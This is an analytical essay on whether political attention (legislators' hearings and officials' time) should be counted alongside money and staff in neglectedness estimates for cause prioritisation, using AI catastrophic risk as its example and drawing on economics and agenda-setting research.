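# Whether political attention should count as a resource in neglectedness estimates

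## What a neglectedness estimate counts

A neglectedness estimate measures how much effort already goes to a problem, usually in money per year or number of staff. Funders and careers advisers use it to judge how much good one more dollar or worker would do, on the reasoning that the first people to reach a problem take its easiest opportunities. These measures work tolerably well for malaria, where most of the effort consists of things somebody buys. They work less well for catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence, because much of what anyone might do about that risk depends on action by legislatures and agencies. Legislators and officials have few hours to spare for the subject, and nobody records those hours as spending on it. Whether an estimate should include them depends first on what it is used for.

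### The formula

The estimate is one of three factors in a method known as ITN, for importance, tractability and neglectedness. According to EA Forum's *ITN framework*, a reference entry on the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, Holden Karnofsky developed the method around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, which later became the funder Open Philanthropy, and Owen Cotton-Barratt worked out a quantitative version in late 2014. The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours adopted that version, calling the factors scale, solvability and neglectedness. Each is a ratio:

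- scale = good done ÷ share of the problem solved
- solvability = share of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
- neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar (or extra person)

Multiplying scale, tractability and neglectedness cancels the share solved and the percentage increase in resources, leaving good done per extra dollar. Suppose a problem receives $100 million a year, solving all of it would add a million years of healthy life, and a 1% rise in resources would solve 0.05% of it. The 1% rise costs $1 million and adds 500 healthy years, so a healthy year costs $2,000. The neglectedness factor, which is one divided by the current total, only converts dollars into percentages in this calculation.

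That small job carries a large assumption. Call the current total R, and let f(R) be the share of the problem that R solves. If the whole solution is worth S, one more dollar is worth S × f′(R), where f′(R) is the slope of the curve at the present level of effort. Multiplying and dividing by R gives the three factors:

S × [R × f′(R)] × [1/R]

This is an identity and holds for any smooth curve, but it is useful only when the middle term, solvability, stays fairly steady as R changes. If returns were constant, so that every dollar solved the same share of the problem, solvability would rise in proportion to R and cancel the 1/R. We could then learn nothing about the effect of the next dollar from the current total. If instead each doubling of resources solves the same share (logarithmic returns), the slope is k/R for some constant k. Solvability is then always k, and past effort changes the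 effect of the next dollar only through neglectedness. 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* illustrates this with two problems, one receiving $1 billion a year and the other $10 billion. Doubling the second budget costs ten times as much and buys the same proportional progress, so a dollar there does a tenth as much.

Cotton-Barratt, writing for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, gives a reason to expect returns of roughly this shape. Suppose a field contains many separate problems whose difficulties are spread evenly over several orders of magnitude, with no strong link between a problem's difficulty and the benefit of solving it. People solve the easy ones first. Each tenfold step up in difficulty then contains about as many problems, and about as much benefit, as the step before, but takes ten times the resources to solve. Cotton-Barratt's examples of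 such fields include research and lobbying for a range of related policy changes, so political work falls within the method's intended range.

He also notes that the law fits the start and end of a field poorly, and that it fails when one discovery is worth far more than the rest, because returns then come in a jump. (A field whose value depended on a single statute would be like that, although Cotton-Barratt argues that *expected* returns on one problem of unknown difficulty are often still roughly logarithmic.) He cites work by Roland Wagner-Döbler that found a logarithmic pattern in mature scientific fields and a square-root pattern in new ones, though the measure, a count of first-rate contributors, may be a weak proxy for progress. Under a square-root curve, increasing resources tenfold cuts the value of the next dollar by a factor of about three, compared with ten under a logarithmic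 curve. 80,000 Hours allows that returns may even increase while fewer than about 100 people work on an issue, and the EA Forum summarises an argument by Saulius Šimčikas that a cause can be too neglected, because the first people to work on a very novel cause must bear its setup costs. For problems with constant or increasing returns, Will MacAskill, Teruji Thomas and Aron Vallinder replace neglectedness with a factor they call leverage, which describes how existing work raises or lowers the value of additional work.

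### The crowdedness table

80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* uses a logarithmic scale because problems differ so much in size. A difference of two points represents a factor of ten, and the estimator adds the scores for the three factors instead of multiplying the quantities. The neglectedness scores come from this table, in which a high score means few resources.

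| Score | Active supporters | Full-time staff | Direct spending per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 billion | 1 million | $100 billion |
| 2 | 100 million | 100,000 | $10 billion |
| 4 | 10 million | 10,000 | $1 billion |
| 6 | 1 million | 1,000 | $100 million |
| 8 | 100,000 | 100 | $10 million |
| 10 | 10,000 | 10 | $1 million |
| 12 | at most 1,000 | at most 1 | at most $100,000 |

Where several kinds of input go to the same problem, the rule is to use the column with the lowest score, because most of the resources lie there. Suppose governments and charities spend $10 billion a year on a problem and 1,000 people work on it full time. The money scores 2 and the staff score 6, so the problem's score is 2. (The worked example that 80,000 Hours prints beside the rule gives this same money a 4, which is the table's score for $1 billion. The table is the better guide.)

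The rule does not add the columns, and there are good reasons not to. Salaries come out of spending, so adding staff to spending would count many workers twice. It would also change the score very little. Each row of the table implies that one full-time worker is equivalent to $100,000 a year or 1,000 active supporters, which makes a supporter worth $100. 80,000 Hours gives no argument for these rates. At these rates, the 1,000 staff in the example are equivalent to $100 million, or 1% of the money, and adding them would move the score from 2 to about 1.99. Even in the worst case, with three separate columns of equal weight, the lowest-score rule understates the total by a factor of three, which changes the score by just under one point. 80,000 Hours treats a gap of three points or fewer between two problems' overall scores as a close call.

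Political attention has no column of its own, but the other columns include some of it. A committee aide who works on AI risk all year counts as full-time staff. A senator who champions a bill on the subject counts as one active supporter, valued at $100. That value is absurdly low for a senator, so a fourth column for political attention would need a better exchange rate. Under the lowest-score rule, the new column would then matter only if attention, once converted, outweighed both the money and the staff.

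### Direct and indirect effort

The spending column covers direct effort, meaning money and work that people deliberately aim at the problem. Indirect effort is help that comes from people pursuing something else. The standard example is ageing. Few researchers set out to prevent its causes, but general biomedical research answers many of the same questions, and 80,000 Hours thinks that most of the progress on ageing has probably come from that research. It still generally scores only direct effort, because indirect effort is hard to measure and even harder to weight by usefulness.

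An estimate can leave out most of the effort a problem receives without harm, so long as the estimator judges solvability on the same basis. Suppose for simplicity that a problem receives $100 million of direct effort and $900 million of indirect effort, and that the two are equally useful per dollar. An estimator who counts both starts from $1 billion and scores neglectedness at 4. One who counts only direct effort scores it at 6, so the problem looks ten times more neglected. But the second estimator must then judge solvability by what a 1% rise in direct effort would achieve. That rise is $1 million rather than $10 million, so it achieves a tenth of the progress. The solvability score is therefore two points lower, and the two estimates agree overall.

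The error comes from mixing the bases. If the estimator takes neglectedness from the $100 million but guesses solvability as though nobody else were working on the problem, the result is ten times too high. *ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs*, a set of notes on back-of-the-envelope calculations, gives the example of "improving institutional decision-making". An estimator can easily measure its importance by the value of saner institutions, but its neglectedness by only the few people who use that phrase as a job description, ignoring everyone else whose work makes institutions saner. The notes also point out that comparing two problems in dollars alone is misleading when one receives much more non-financial effort, such as volunteering, than the other.

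A hearing can contribute to work on a problem directly or indirectly. When legislators hold a hearing on catastrophic risk from AI, they deliberately give time to that problem, which looks like direct effort. A hearing on AI and employment can help with catastrophic risk indirectly, if members come away with a better understanding of how the systems work. An estimator may leave both hearings out of the neglectedness total, provided the solvability judgement describes the legislature as it is, including its members' existing interest in the problem. The attention then raises or lowers the estimated return on the next dollar. But the estimator should not score the problem as crowded because Congress is busy with it, and then raise solvability for the same reason, without showing that these are separate effects.

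### Competing definitions

So far neglectedness has meant a quantity of resources. People also use the word in other senses, and the case for counting attention differs between them. *Complications in evaluating neglectedness* (Oesterheld, 2017) distinguishes three senses. In the first, a cause is neglected if more resources would lead people to carry out more promising interventions. In the second, it is neglected if you care about it much more than the rest of society does. The third, used by 80,000 Hours, is how many people or dollars the problem now gets.

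Oesterheld observes that the first sense is close to an expected value calculation, and that the other two matter only as proxies for it. He expects most people to use the proxies in practice because they are easier to measure. But he worries about converting them back into the first sense, because the curve relating resources already invested to the value of the next dollar can differ in scale and shape between problems.

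Political attention affects neglectedness differently under each of these senses. A resource count measures people and dollars, so an estimator can include attention only by converting it into one of them. If neglectedness depends on how much society cares about a problem, a series of hearings is evidence that others now value it, and so lowers its neglectedness whether or not the hearings achieve anything. In the expected-value sense, attention could raise or lower neglectedness, because it might mean that others have already taken the best opportunities, or it might have created new ones. Two people could therefore agree on all the facts and still disagree about how neglected the problem is.

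In *Strategic Cause Selection*, Coefficient Giving, the funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, considers whether a cause already receives "adequate attention and resources" and says it prefers causes that get less attention from donors, businesses and governments. Read literally, this would include a legislature's interest in the estimate, but the examples concern only money. Cancer causes roughly eight times as many deaths as tuberculosis but receives roughly 100 times as much annual research funding (over $80 billion against $800 million). The case that lead poisoning is neglected likewise rests on $10–15 million a year of philanthropic funding. "Attention" here seems to be a looser word for funding, so it would be a mistake to cite the criterion to support counting legislative hearings.

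In its introductory guide, 80,000 Hours suggests asking how many people have heard of an issue, then calls an estimate of the resources devoted to it the most objective measure. *ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs* cautions that a heavily discussed problem may still be getting little investment.

Fundraising appeals use "neglected" in a further sense, for a cause that gets less than it would in an ideal world. *Everything is neglected*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that this is true of virtually every cause. Charitable giving has held at around 2% of income for decades, so a dollar that one organisation raises normally comes from another. Much the same objection applies to politics, since almost every advocate can truthfully say that legislators should spend more time on their issue.

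### Political attention

Here, political attention means the time and agenda space that legislators and officials give to an issue. This is close to political scientist John Kingdon's description of a government's agenda as the subjects to which officials "are paying some serious attention at any given time" (quoted in Maricopa Community Colleges' *Agendas and Agenda Setting*). Scholars have also tried to measure political attention. Dowding, Hindmoor and Martin (2015), in *The Comparative Policy Agendas Project*, trace one such effort to the Policy Agendas Project, a data collection that began in the United States in the early 1990s.

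Attention in this sense doesn't imply agreement or action. A committee chair who holds a hearing to defeat a proposal gives it attention but not support. Attention is also separate from legal authority. An agency may have the power to regulate a product for years while no senior official there thinks about it, and legislators may discuss a matter at length without having jurisdiction over it. Budgets are different from attention too. Appropriated money already counts as spending, so an estimator who also counted the attention that led to the appropriation would need to explain why the two are separate efforts.

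How much political attention achieves is disputed, or at least depends on the level of government. The textbook chapter *Agenda-setting*, on the European Union, treats attention as a necessary condition for doing anything about an issue. It is clearly not sufficient. Signé (2026), in *From agenda setting to policy adoption*, notes that limits on attention and resources keep most problems off government agendas, and asks why governments never adopt some of the policies that do get on. Attention from politicians may not always be necessary either. Baumgartner and Timmermans (2012), in *Analyzing Patterns of Government Attention and What Drives Them*, note that specialised policy communities handle much of the daily business of government as routine, below the level where politicians set the agenda. A technical standard can move forward in such a community without a minister ever hearing of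 it. Attention could still be a necessary condition if the term covers the specialists too, but then an estimate has to count much more than hearings, and much of that attention already exists in the form of staff.

To place political attention in the formula, an estimator has to decide what kind of thing it is. It may be an input that policymaking uses up, like money and working hours. It may be an enabling condition that makes other people's money and work more productive, even though they do not spend the attention itself. Or it may be a result of advocacy, which earlier money and work produced and later work draws on.

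## How to tell an input from a condition or a result

To decide whether attention is an input, a condition or a result, an estimator needs a test that works for any candidate for the total. 80,000 Hours leaves open what counts as a resource, since it allows a unit to be a year of labour, a dollar "or some other measure". Its restriction to direct effort would still admit both a hearing on AI catastrophe and a statute that Congress passed for the same purpose, though a statute is hard to express in dollars.

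A stricter sorting has to start from the formula, which divides one by the total resources to find the percentage increase an extra dollar buys. The five questions below are based on that use of the total and don't come from a published checklist.

1. Does using the thing for one issue leave less of it for others?
2. Can the donor or worker whose effect the estimate describes supply more of it?
3. Does it exchange for money or labour at a known rate?
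4. Does more of it lower the value of the next dollar?
5. Is it missing from the total so far?

People compare neglectedness scores in order to decide which problem should get a dollar that only one of them can have. Something that serves every problem at once poses no such choice, hence the question about other issues. The question about supply is there because the total should hold only resources of a kind that the extra dollar or person can increase. (The kind is what counts here. A private donor cannot spend the Treasury's money, but a donated dollar can do the same work as a government dollar, so government spending belongs in the total.)

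The total is a single number, so its parts must be converted to a common unit. Because the formula divides by the total, anything an estimator adds to it lowers the estimated value of the next dollar, which is a mistake if the thing added actually raises that value. Asking what is missing helps prevent double counting.

### Money, researchers and legal authority

Three familiar things show how the questions work.

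| Question | Money | Researchers' time | Legal authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves less for other issues? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Can the donor or worker supply it? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Known exchange rate? | Yes | Roughly, through salaries | No |
| Lowers the value of the next dollar? | Usually | Sometimes | Seldom |
| Missing from the total? | If nobody has counted it yet | Only when the spending figure omits the salary | Yes |

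Money is the easy case, and the only risk is counting it twice. If a foundation gives a university $5 million and the university spends it on research, the problem has received $5 million, even though the money appears in both institutions' accounts.

Researchers' time is also used up, since a year spent on one problem can't be spent on another. Converting it to money is less precise. The crowdedness table's $100,000 a year is an average, and another good researcher may be worth many times the salary in a field with plenty of money and few people able to do the work. Adding most researchers' time to the total would double-count it, because their pay is already in the spending figure. The exceptions are volunteers, and academics whose universities pay them from a budget that the estimator has not looked at.

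Suppose a statute lets an agency demand safety tests of a product before anyone sells it. The agency can use this power against one manufacturer and still have it for the next. Each use takes staff time, which the agency's budget already records. To double its inspections, the agency needs twice as many inspectors and laboratories, but not a second statute. No donor can grant the power, and nobody sells it. It usually makes other spending more valuable, because research into better safety tests matters more when somebody can require manufacturers to run them. Money spent campaigning for the statute is the exception, since most of that work loses its value once the statute passes.

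The answer to the last question is yes for legal authority, because no budget lists it. Something's absence from a total is therefore a poor reason to add it.

A candidate belongs in the total if the answer to all five questions is yes. One that fails only because the total already includes it should stay out, which is usually the case for an intermediate result, such as support that paid staff have won. Legal authority is an enabling condition, so its effect belongs in the solvability judgement. Some inputs run out and can be supplied by people, but having more of them also makes money more useful. Adding these inputs to the money would give the wrong answer.

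Economists use the word "input" more broadly than this. Romer's *Endogenous Technological Change* treats technology as an input to production even though using it does not use it up. Romer calls such inputs nonrival, meaning people can use them in more than one activity at once, and gives chip designs and metallurgical formulas as examples. Another way to describe them is that the first unit costs a great deal and later units cost nothing. Legal authority fits that description fairly well, so an economist could reasonably call it an input. But it still could not go into the total. Suppose a general product-safety law helps with five separate problems and an estimator values it at $100 million under each. The five totals would together include $500 million for one law.

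### Three equations

The difference between the roles is clearer in symbols. Let M be the money going to a problem each year, in millions of dollars, and let V be the progress it produces. If money were the only thing that mattered, the logarithmic law that Cotton-Barratt defends would give V = ln M, once the units of progress are chosen to suit. Only comparisons between the resulting numbers mean anything. Political attention, written a, can enter in three ways:

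- added to the total: V = ln(M + ka)
- as a condition: V = A(a) × ln M
- as a result: a = g(M, events)

In the sum, k is the exchange rate between attention and money, in millions of dollars per unit of attention. In the equation for a condition, A(a) is a multiplier that depends on attention and determines how productive money is. In the equation for a result, g is whatever process turns spending and events nobody paid for into attention. The sum and the multiplier are rival accounts of what attention does. The equation for a result describes only where attention comes from, so it can be true alongside either.

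The value of the next dollar is the slope of V as M rises with attention held fixed. It is 1/(M + ka) for the sum and A/M for the condition. More attention lowers the first and, if A rises with attention, raises the second. When money and attention grow together, A/M rises if A grows by a larger factor than M and falls if M grows by the larger factor.

Suppose annual spending on a problem doubles from $100 million to $200 million while legislators go from ignoring the problem to taking it up, and their attention makes each dollar three times as productive as it would otherwise be. A then rises from 1 to 3, and the value of the next million dollars rises from 1/100, or 0.010, to 3/200, or 0.015. If an estimator instead values the new attention at $100 million and adds it to spending, the result is 1/300, or 0.0033. Ignoring attention altogether gives 1/200, or 0.005. The next million dollars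 is therefore 50% more valuable than before under the first treatment and two-thirds less valuable under the second, so the choice between them determines whether the problem appears to have become a better or a worse place for money.

The tripling is invented, and whether A/M rises or falls depends on it. If attention made money only twice as productive, A/M would stay at 0.010, and if it made money 1.5 times as productive, A/M would fall to 0.0075. In that last case both treatments imply that the next dollar is worth less than before, though by different amounts. An estimator who treats attention as a condition therefore need not conclude that a problem becomes more promising when politicians notice it, because the money may have come in faster than the conditions improved.

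On the scale that 80,000 Hours uses, the disagreement is also smaller than it looks. The gap between 0.015 and 0.0033 is a factor of 4.5, or about 1.3 points, which counts as a close call when comparing problems. The gap would matter more to a funder deciding whether to give the same problem more or less than last year.

Where progress can be measured, the two equations make different predictions. Under the logarithmic law, spending that grows by a steady percentage produces progress in a straight line. Cotton-Barratt's example is the number of newly approved drugs in the United States, which has followed a roughly straight line over time despite exponentially growing resources (he notes that other causes may be involved). If spending on a problem grows by 10% a year, progress runs at 0.10 a year with A at 1 and 0.30 with A at 3. If attention is instead more of the same resource, worth $100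 million beside $200 million of money, the same growth in spending gives only 0.067 a year. If a field's progress speeds up after it gains attention, without a matching jump in the growth of spending, attention looks more like a condition than an input. Catastrophic risk has no count comparable to drug approvals, so there the choice between the equations rests on argument about how attention works.

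The equation for a result leads to double counting. Suppose that $10 million of the $200 million went on briefing legislators, and an estimator values the resulting attention at what it cost to produce. Then ka is $10 million, and the total comes to $210 million although only $200 million of effort exists. The legislators' own hours are a separate resource outside the advocates' budget, so an estimator could add those without counting the briefings again. But the price would then have to be for the legislators' hours, not for the briefings.

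If attention is both a result of spending and a condition for it, a dollar can either fund ordinary work, worth A/M, or fund advocacy, which raises A for all the other dollars. To value the advocacy, an estimator has to say how much progress the existing money produces. That progress is V = A × ln(M/M₀), where M₀ is the level of spending at which progress begins. If $1 million of advocacy raises A from 3 to 3.01 when M is $200 million, it adds about 0.053 to progress with M₀ at $1 million, and about 0.030 with M₀ at $10 million. Spending the same $1 million on ordinary work would add 0.015 in either case.

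Advocacy wins in this example because of the assumed gain of 0.01, for which there is no evidence. Even with better evidence about advocacy, its estimated value would still depend on M₀, which lies at the start of a field, where the logarithmic law is least reliable. The value of an ordinary dollar does not depend on M₀. The equation for a condition is therefore much more reliable for estimating what money achieves in a given political climate than for estimating the value of changing that climate.

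### Substitutes and complements

Two inputs are substitutes if more of one lowers the marginal value of the other, and complements if more of one raises it. The sum M + ka treats attention as a perfect substitute for money, because one unit of attention has the same effect as k units of money, however much of either the field already has. The multiplier A(a) treats attention as a complement to money, as long as A increases with a.

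A may also fall. If attention turns a problem into a partisan quarrel, the same briefing or technical report may achieve less than before. The next dollar is then worth less, as it would be if attention were a substitute, but the two cases differ in total progress. A substitute has already done some of the work, so the problem is closer to solved and less is left for the next dollar to do, whereas hostile attention leaves the problem further from a solution. Only the substitute should make the problem look more crowded, and an estimator who checked only the value of the next dollar could confuse the two.

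Economists have worked out when different things can legitimately be treated as one quantity, mainly because they wanted to speak of "capital" when a country owns lathes, lorries and office buildings. *The Measurement of Capital Aggregates* (Brown, 1980) reviews the results. One, due to Wassily Leontief, concerns two kinds of machine used with labour. An analyst can replace the two with a single index of capital only if the rate at which one kind of machine substitutes for the other does not depend on the amount of labour. Suppose that ten workers make 100 units with three machines of the first kind and one of the second, and also with two of the first and three of the second. If the condition holds, the two mixes will also make equal amounts with twenty workers. If one mix then makes more than the other, no single index can replace the two kinds of machine.

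A plain sum also requires the rate to be constant. Brown also reports Franklin Fisher's work on firms that own different capital goods and have constant returns to scale. A capital total exists for such firms only if each good is "equivalent in all respects to more of the same capital good". In Brown's classroom example, sound equipment would have to count as, say, three times the number of desks.

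Leontief's condition, applied to attention, requires that the number of dollars a hearing can replace not depend on how many researchers the field has. This seems unlikely, because a committee needs people who can explain a technical risk, and a hearing without competent witnesses probably replaces very little money.

An obvious objection is that the condition would rule out every neglectedness total, not only those that include attention. Kevin Bryan, quoted in Equitable Growth's *Morning Must-Read* (2014), calls the conditions for adding up factors of production "ridiculously stringent" and points out that the best mix of different kinds of truck depends on how much labour a firm has. If different kinds of truck cannot be added together, money and researchers surely cannot be either, so it would be unfair to single out attention.

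The reply has some force, but money and paid staff have a second justification that attention lacks. Brown explains that John Hicks showed people may treat a collection of different things as a single commodity so long as their relative prices stay fixed. The things need not be substitutes. Bed nets and the workers who deliver them are complements, since neither is much use without the other, but someone with a malaria budget can move money between them, and will do so until the last dollar spent on each does about the same good. The size of the budget then describes the effort reasonably well, even without a list of what the money bought. Brown adds that changes in relative prices do less damage to this method than violations of the conditions on production do to the others.

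Nobody holds a budget that covers both research and committee hearings. A funder who thinks a problem has too much research and too few hearings cannot cancel a grant and buy a hearing at a posted price. Hicks's method requires fixed relative prices, so it cannot be used to add the two. The remaining method is substitution at a known rate, which could bring attention into the total only if somebody showed that attention can substitute for money and at what rate.

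*A formalization of negelectness and it’s implications*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, illustrates how far a total can mislead when inputs are complements. It puts political capital in the list of inputs, beside money, talent and ideas, and has a separate productivity term A that multiplies them all. The numerical example has just two inputs, labour L and capital K, combined in the form that economists call Cobb-Douglas:

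output = A × L^½ × K^½

The post sets A at 100 for both of its fields and assumes that a unit of output is worth the same in each. Malaria nets have 100 units of capital and 10 of labour, and produce 3,162. Carbon dioxide reduction has 30 units of each, and produces 3,000. Adding capital and labour gives 110 units of resources for malaria nets and 60 for carbon dioxide reduction, so carbon dioxide reduction looks nearly twice as neglected. But an extra unit of labour adds about 158 to output in malaria nets and only 50 in carbon dioxide reduction. A worker who chose carbon dioxide reduction because of the count would do about a third as much good as in malaria nets.

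A donor using the same count would choose correctly, because an extra unit of capital adds about 16 in malaria nets and 50 in carbon dioxide. The total cannot be right for both a donor and a worker, because malaria nets have plenty of money but are short of workers. The post concludes that an estimator should not combine money and talent in one judgement about neglectedness.

If labour in this example were attention, the value of the donor's next dollar would depend on the ratio of attention to money. Doubling both would leave that value unchanged, but an estimator who added them together would conclude that it had halved. So even if attention is a genuine input, one that runs out and that somebody supplies, adding it to spending could still mislead donors.

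The post does not explain why it lists political capital as an input, and the phrase may mean something other than attention. People generally use it for influence that a person or organisation has built up and can spend, so that asking a senator for one favour leaves less goodwill for the next. An advocacy group can supply political capital and run out of it, but the attention belongs to the senator. The post's list is therefore weak support for counting attention as an input, though its separation of inputs from A is useful whether attention counts as an input or as part of A.

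### Whether the label matters

The same post lists ideas among the inputs and then suggests the ideas of effective altruism as an example of A. That may be a slip, but it points to a serious objection to the whole exercise, which is that any condition can be renamed an input. For example, the Cobb-Douglas formula can be read as having two inputs, money and attention, or as having one input, money, and a productivity term that grows with the square root of attention. Both readings give the same output and the same value for the next dollar, so no experiment could distinguish them.

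The numbers from the earlier example support the objection. In the later situation, M is $200 million and A is 3. Suppose attention really is a condition, so that the next million dollars is worth 0.015. An estimator who leaves attention out of the total has R = 200 and needs a solvability of 3 to get that value. One who adds $100 million for attention has R = 300 and needs a solvability of 4.5. Both get 0.015, just as counting indirect effort and leaving it out gave the same answer.

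The two estimates agree only if the second estimator notices that solvability has gone from 1 to 4.5, which is hard. 80,000 Hours considers solvability typically the hardest of the three factors to score, and for problems that need new techniques the scores are usually judgement calls. An estimator who adds attention to the total and leaves solvability at 1 gets 0.0033. One who leaves attention out and also forgets to adjust solvability gets 0.005, which is also wrong but closer to correct. In practice, the label affects the answer because people forget to make the adjustments that go with it.

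Counting attention as a resource also changes the neglectedness score, which people often quote by itself. Raising the total from $200 million to $300 million lowers the score by only about a third of a point. If the estimator values attention at $1.8 billion, though, the total becomes $2 billion and the score drops by two points. A reader who sees only that score will conclude that the problem has become ten times more crowded.

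The 80,000 Hours rubric scores solvability by what would happen if direct effort doubled. If the total includes attention, doubling it means doubling both attention and money, but a donor can only double the money. The donor will then be credited with the effect of a change in the legislature that somebody else would have to make. An estimator who includes attention should instead ask what the same increase would achieve if all of it came as money.

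The right label may depend on who is using the estimate. For a senator deciding whether to spend a week on AI risk, the input is the senator's time, and the money that foundations have already put into research is a condition that makes that time more or less productive. The senator's estimate should count other legislators' time in the total and put the researchers' budgets into solvability, which is the reverse of what a donor should do with the same facts.

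Some facts about political attention don't depend on the reader or the label. If legislators' time is limited, a hearing on AI takes the place of something else, perhaps a hearing on drug prices, and whatever good the other hearing would have done is lost. An estimator who counts attention under solvability still has to subtract that loss.

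## Legislators' and officials' time as a scarce input

The best argument for including political attention in total resources is that a senator's time is limited, like a foundation's budget. A hearing on AI displaces one on drug prices, just as money a foundation spends on one problem can't be spent on another. It seems arbitrary to count the money and leave out the time.

### What information uses up

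Herbert Simon made the general argument in a 1971 lecture, *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World*. He said that information uses up the attention of the people who receive it, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention", and most of the cost of information therefore falls on the recipient. He advised his friends to include their reading time when working out what the *New York Times* cost them. Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) reprints the main passages.

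The same calculation applies to a policy report. Suppose an institute spends $20,000 writing one on AI catastrophe, and 400 congressional staff each spend two hours reading it. At $50 an hour the reading costs $40,000, so an estimate that counts only the institute's spending misses two-thirds of the resources used. Simon also concluded that a new unit in an organisation relieves its colleagues only if it takes in more information than it puts out. An advocacy group would therefore worsen the shortage of attention by sending Congress another hundred memos, but would ease it by condensing a hundred memos into a page.

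Jones and Baumgartner (2005), in *The Politics of Attention*, apply this to government. Buyers in a market may have to search and pay for information, but officials receive it unprompted from agencies, academics, companies and campaigners, on many topics at once, and much of it is biased or wrong. Their difficulty is deciding which of it to act on, a process Jones and Baumgartner call agenda-setting.

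Governments cope with limited time partly by dividing the work. *Effects of the Core Functions of Government* (Jennings, Bevan and colleagues, 2011) describes how bureaucracies, coalition negotiations and legislative hearings let governments deal with hundreds of issues in parallel. Presidents, prime ministers, legislatures and supreme courts handle fewer issues and come closer to taking them one at a time. Attention is therefore scarcer in some venues than in others. Several committees can hold hearings on the same morning, but a chamber can debate only one bill at a time, so an hour on the floor should displace more other business than an hour in a subcommittee.

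The sociologists Hilgartner and Bosk (1988) had earlier called this kind of limit "carrying capacity" in a model of how social problems rise and fall. Problems compete for places in the media and other public arenas, each of which can hold only so many. According to a summary of their model that Hudson quotes in *Celebrity status*, a few problems reach celebrity, more get some attention because professionals and activists keep them alive, and most stay on the margins.

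### Whether agendas are zero-sum

An hour that a legislator or official spends on one issue obviously can't be spent on another. A stronger claim is that total attention is fixed, so whenever one issue gains attention, another loses it. Researchers call this a zero-sum agenda, and they have tested it mostly on the public and the news media.

Zhu (1992), in *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction*, followed three issues in the United States from June 1990 to April 1991: the federal budget deficit, the Persian Gulf conflict and the recession. He measured concern by the share of people who named each issue as the most important problem facing the country, using 16 national polls. He measured coverage by counting stories on the front page of the *New York Times* and the evening news of three television networks. For two issues, A and B, his model is roughly

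change in concern about A = b × (news about A × concern about B) − c × (news about B × concern about A)

The first term describes people who switch from B to A because of news about A, and the second describes people who switch from A to B. If the agenda is zero-sum, b and c should both be positive.

The deficit and the war behaved as the theory predicts. News about each shifted people's concern away from the other, with coefficients of about 0.5 in both directions. The deficit gained concern around the federal shutdown of October 1990, and the war gained it after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August and again during the American military build-up. The recession didn't fit the theory, because coverage of the deficit or the war increased concern about it. Zhu suggests this was because reporters kept speculating about the effects on the economy.

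Zhu counts four of the six relationships between pairs of issues as competitive and calls competition the predominant norm. But two of the four, in which recession news draws people away from the deficit and the war, are not statistically significant. He had only 16 polls and interpolated linearly between them to get 48 weekly observations. The three issues accounted for only 40% of poll answers, yet the model assumes that people moved only among them, as he acknowledges. Asking for the single most important problem also builds in some of the competition, because a respondent who switches to the war has to drop another issue.

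Later work on the public has mostly supported him. Peng and Zhu studied about 60 years of American public opinion, allowing issues to compete, help one another or coexist, and found that competition prevailed, according to CCR's summary, *Peng and Zhu (2022) Unleashed an Agenda-setting Theory 3.0* (2022). In *Redirecting the Focus of the Agenda*, Jang and Park found that some topics displaced others in South Korean news, blogs and Twitter posts during the four months after the Sewol ferry disaster of 2014.

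For governments the evidence is more mixed. Jennings and colleagues studied the annual speeches in which the executives of Denmark, the Netherlands, Spain, the United Kingdom, France and the United States set out their priorities. When the economy, defence, international affairs or the running of government itself took up more of a speech, the rest of it covered a narrower range of subjects. They had expected law and order to have the same effect, but they don't include it in their summary of the findings. Some of this is arithmetic, since these subjects already fill a large part of most speeches and any increase concentrates the speech further. Still, the finding suggests that an issue a government can choose whether to take up, such as AI risk, is likely to lose its place when there is a war or a recession.

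The main evidence against a fixed total comes from local government. *Why Are Some Policy Agendas Larger than Others?* (2015) compares the council agendas of 98 Danish municipalities over time. Mortensen and Seeberg argue that agendas are limited but not fixed, and that a council with more problems may take on more business instead of trading one problem off against another. If a national legislature could do the same, a new hearing on AI would displace less than a full hearing on other issues. The extra time would still come out of other work, such as members' work in their districts. None of these studies measures how far a national legislature can expand its hearings or floor time, so an estimator has no good figure for how much a hearing on AI displaces.

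### Lobbying as a subsidy

The most useful account of how lobbying combines money and attention treats it as a gift of labour to legislators. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) tries to explain why lobbyists mostly lobby legislators who already agree with them, a pattern found in many studies. If lobbyists buy votes or change minds, they should concentrate on undecided legislators instead.

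Their model assumes that a legislator influences policy through work such as drafting amendments, building coalitions and negotiating. Her office has limited time, staff and information, and she cares about several issues, some more than others. Lobbyists specialize in one of these issues and have time to spend on it. The legislator divides her office's effort between that issue and everything else, as a household divides its budget between food and clothing, so more progress on one means less on the other. The lobbyist expands what her office can do without changing her preferences.

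The effect depends on the kind of help. Suppose an office has 100 hours a week and progress depends only on hours worked. A "simple grant" is free work on AI that the office would otherwise have done itself, such as writing a speech the legislator had already decided to give. A "matching grant" is help given in proportion to the time the office puts in. The numbers below are invented, but the pattern follows from the model.

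| Situation | Office's hours on AI | Lobbyist's hours on AI | Total on AI | Hours on other issues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mildly interested office, no help | 10 | 0 | 10 | 90 |
| Same office, simple grant of 10 hours | 1 | 10 | 11 | 99 |
| Very interested office, no help | 40 | 0 | 40 | 60 |
| Same office, simple grant of 10 hours | 34 | 10 | 44 | 66 |
| Mildly interested office, matching grant | 10 | 10 | 20 | 90 |
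| Mildly interested but more flexible office, matching grant | 15 | 15 | 30 | 85 |

A simple grant of ten hours of a lobbyist's work on AI adds little to an office's total effort on AI. A mildly interested office still devotes a tenth of the total hours to AI, so it moves nine of its own hours to other work and AI gains one. An estimator who counted all ten hours as added effort on AI would overstate the gain tenfold. In a very interested office, AI gains four hours, which is one reason lobbyists prefer their strongest allies.

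Hall and Deardorff think the matching grant is closer to real lobbying. A lobbyist's suggestion for a good amendment has no effect unless the legislator tells an assistant to stop other work and pursue it. Whether other issues then suffer depends on how readily the legislator trades one kind of progress for another. In the last row she does so readily, and the lobbyist has drawn five more of her office's hours to AI but cannot work those hours for her.

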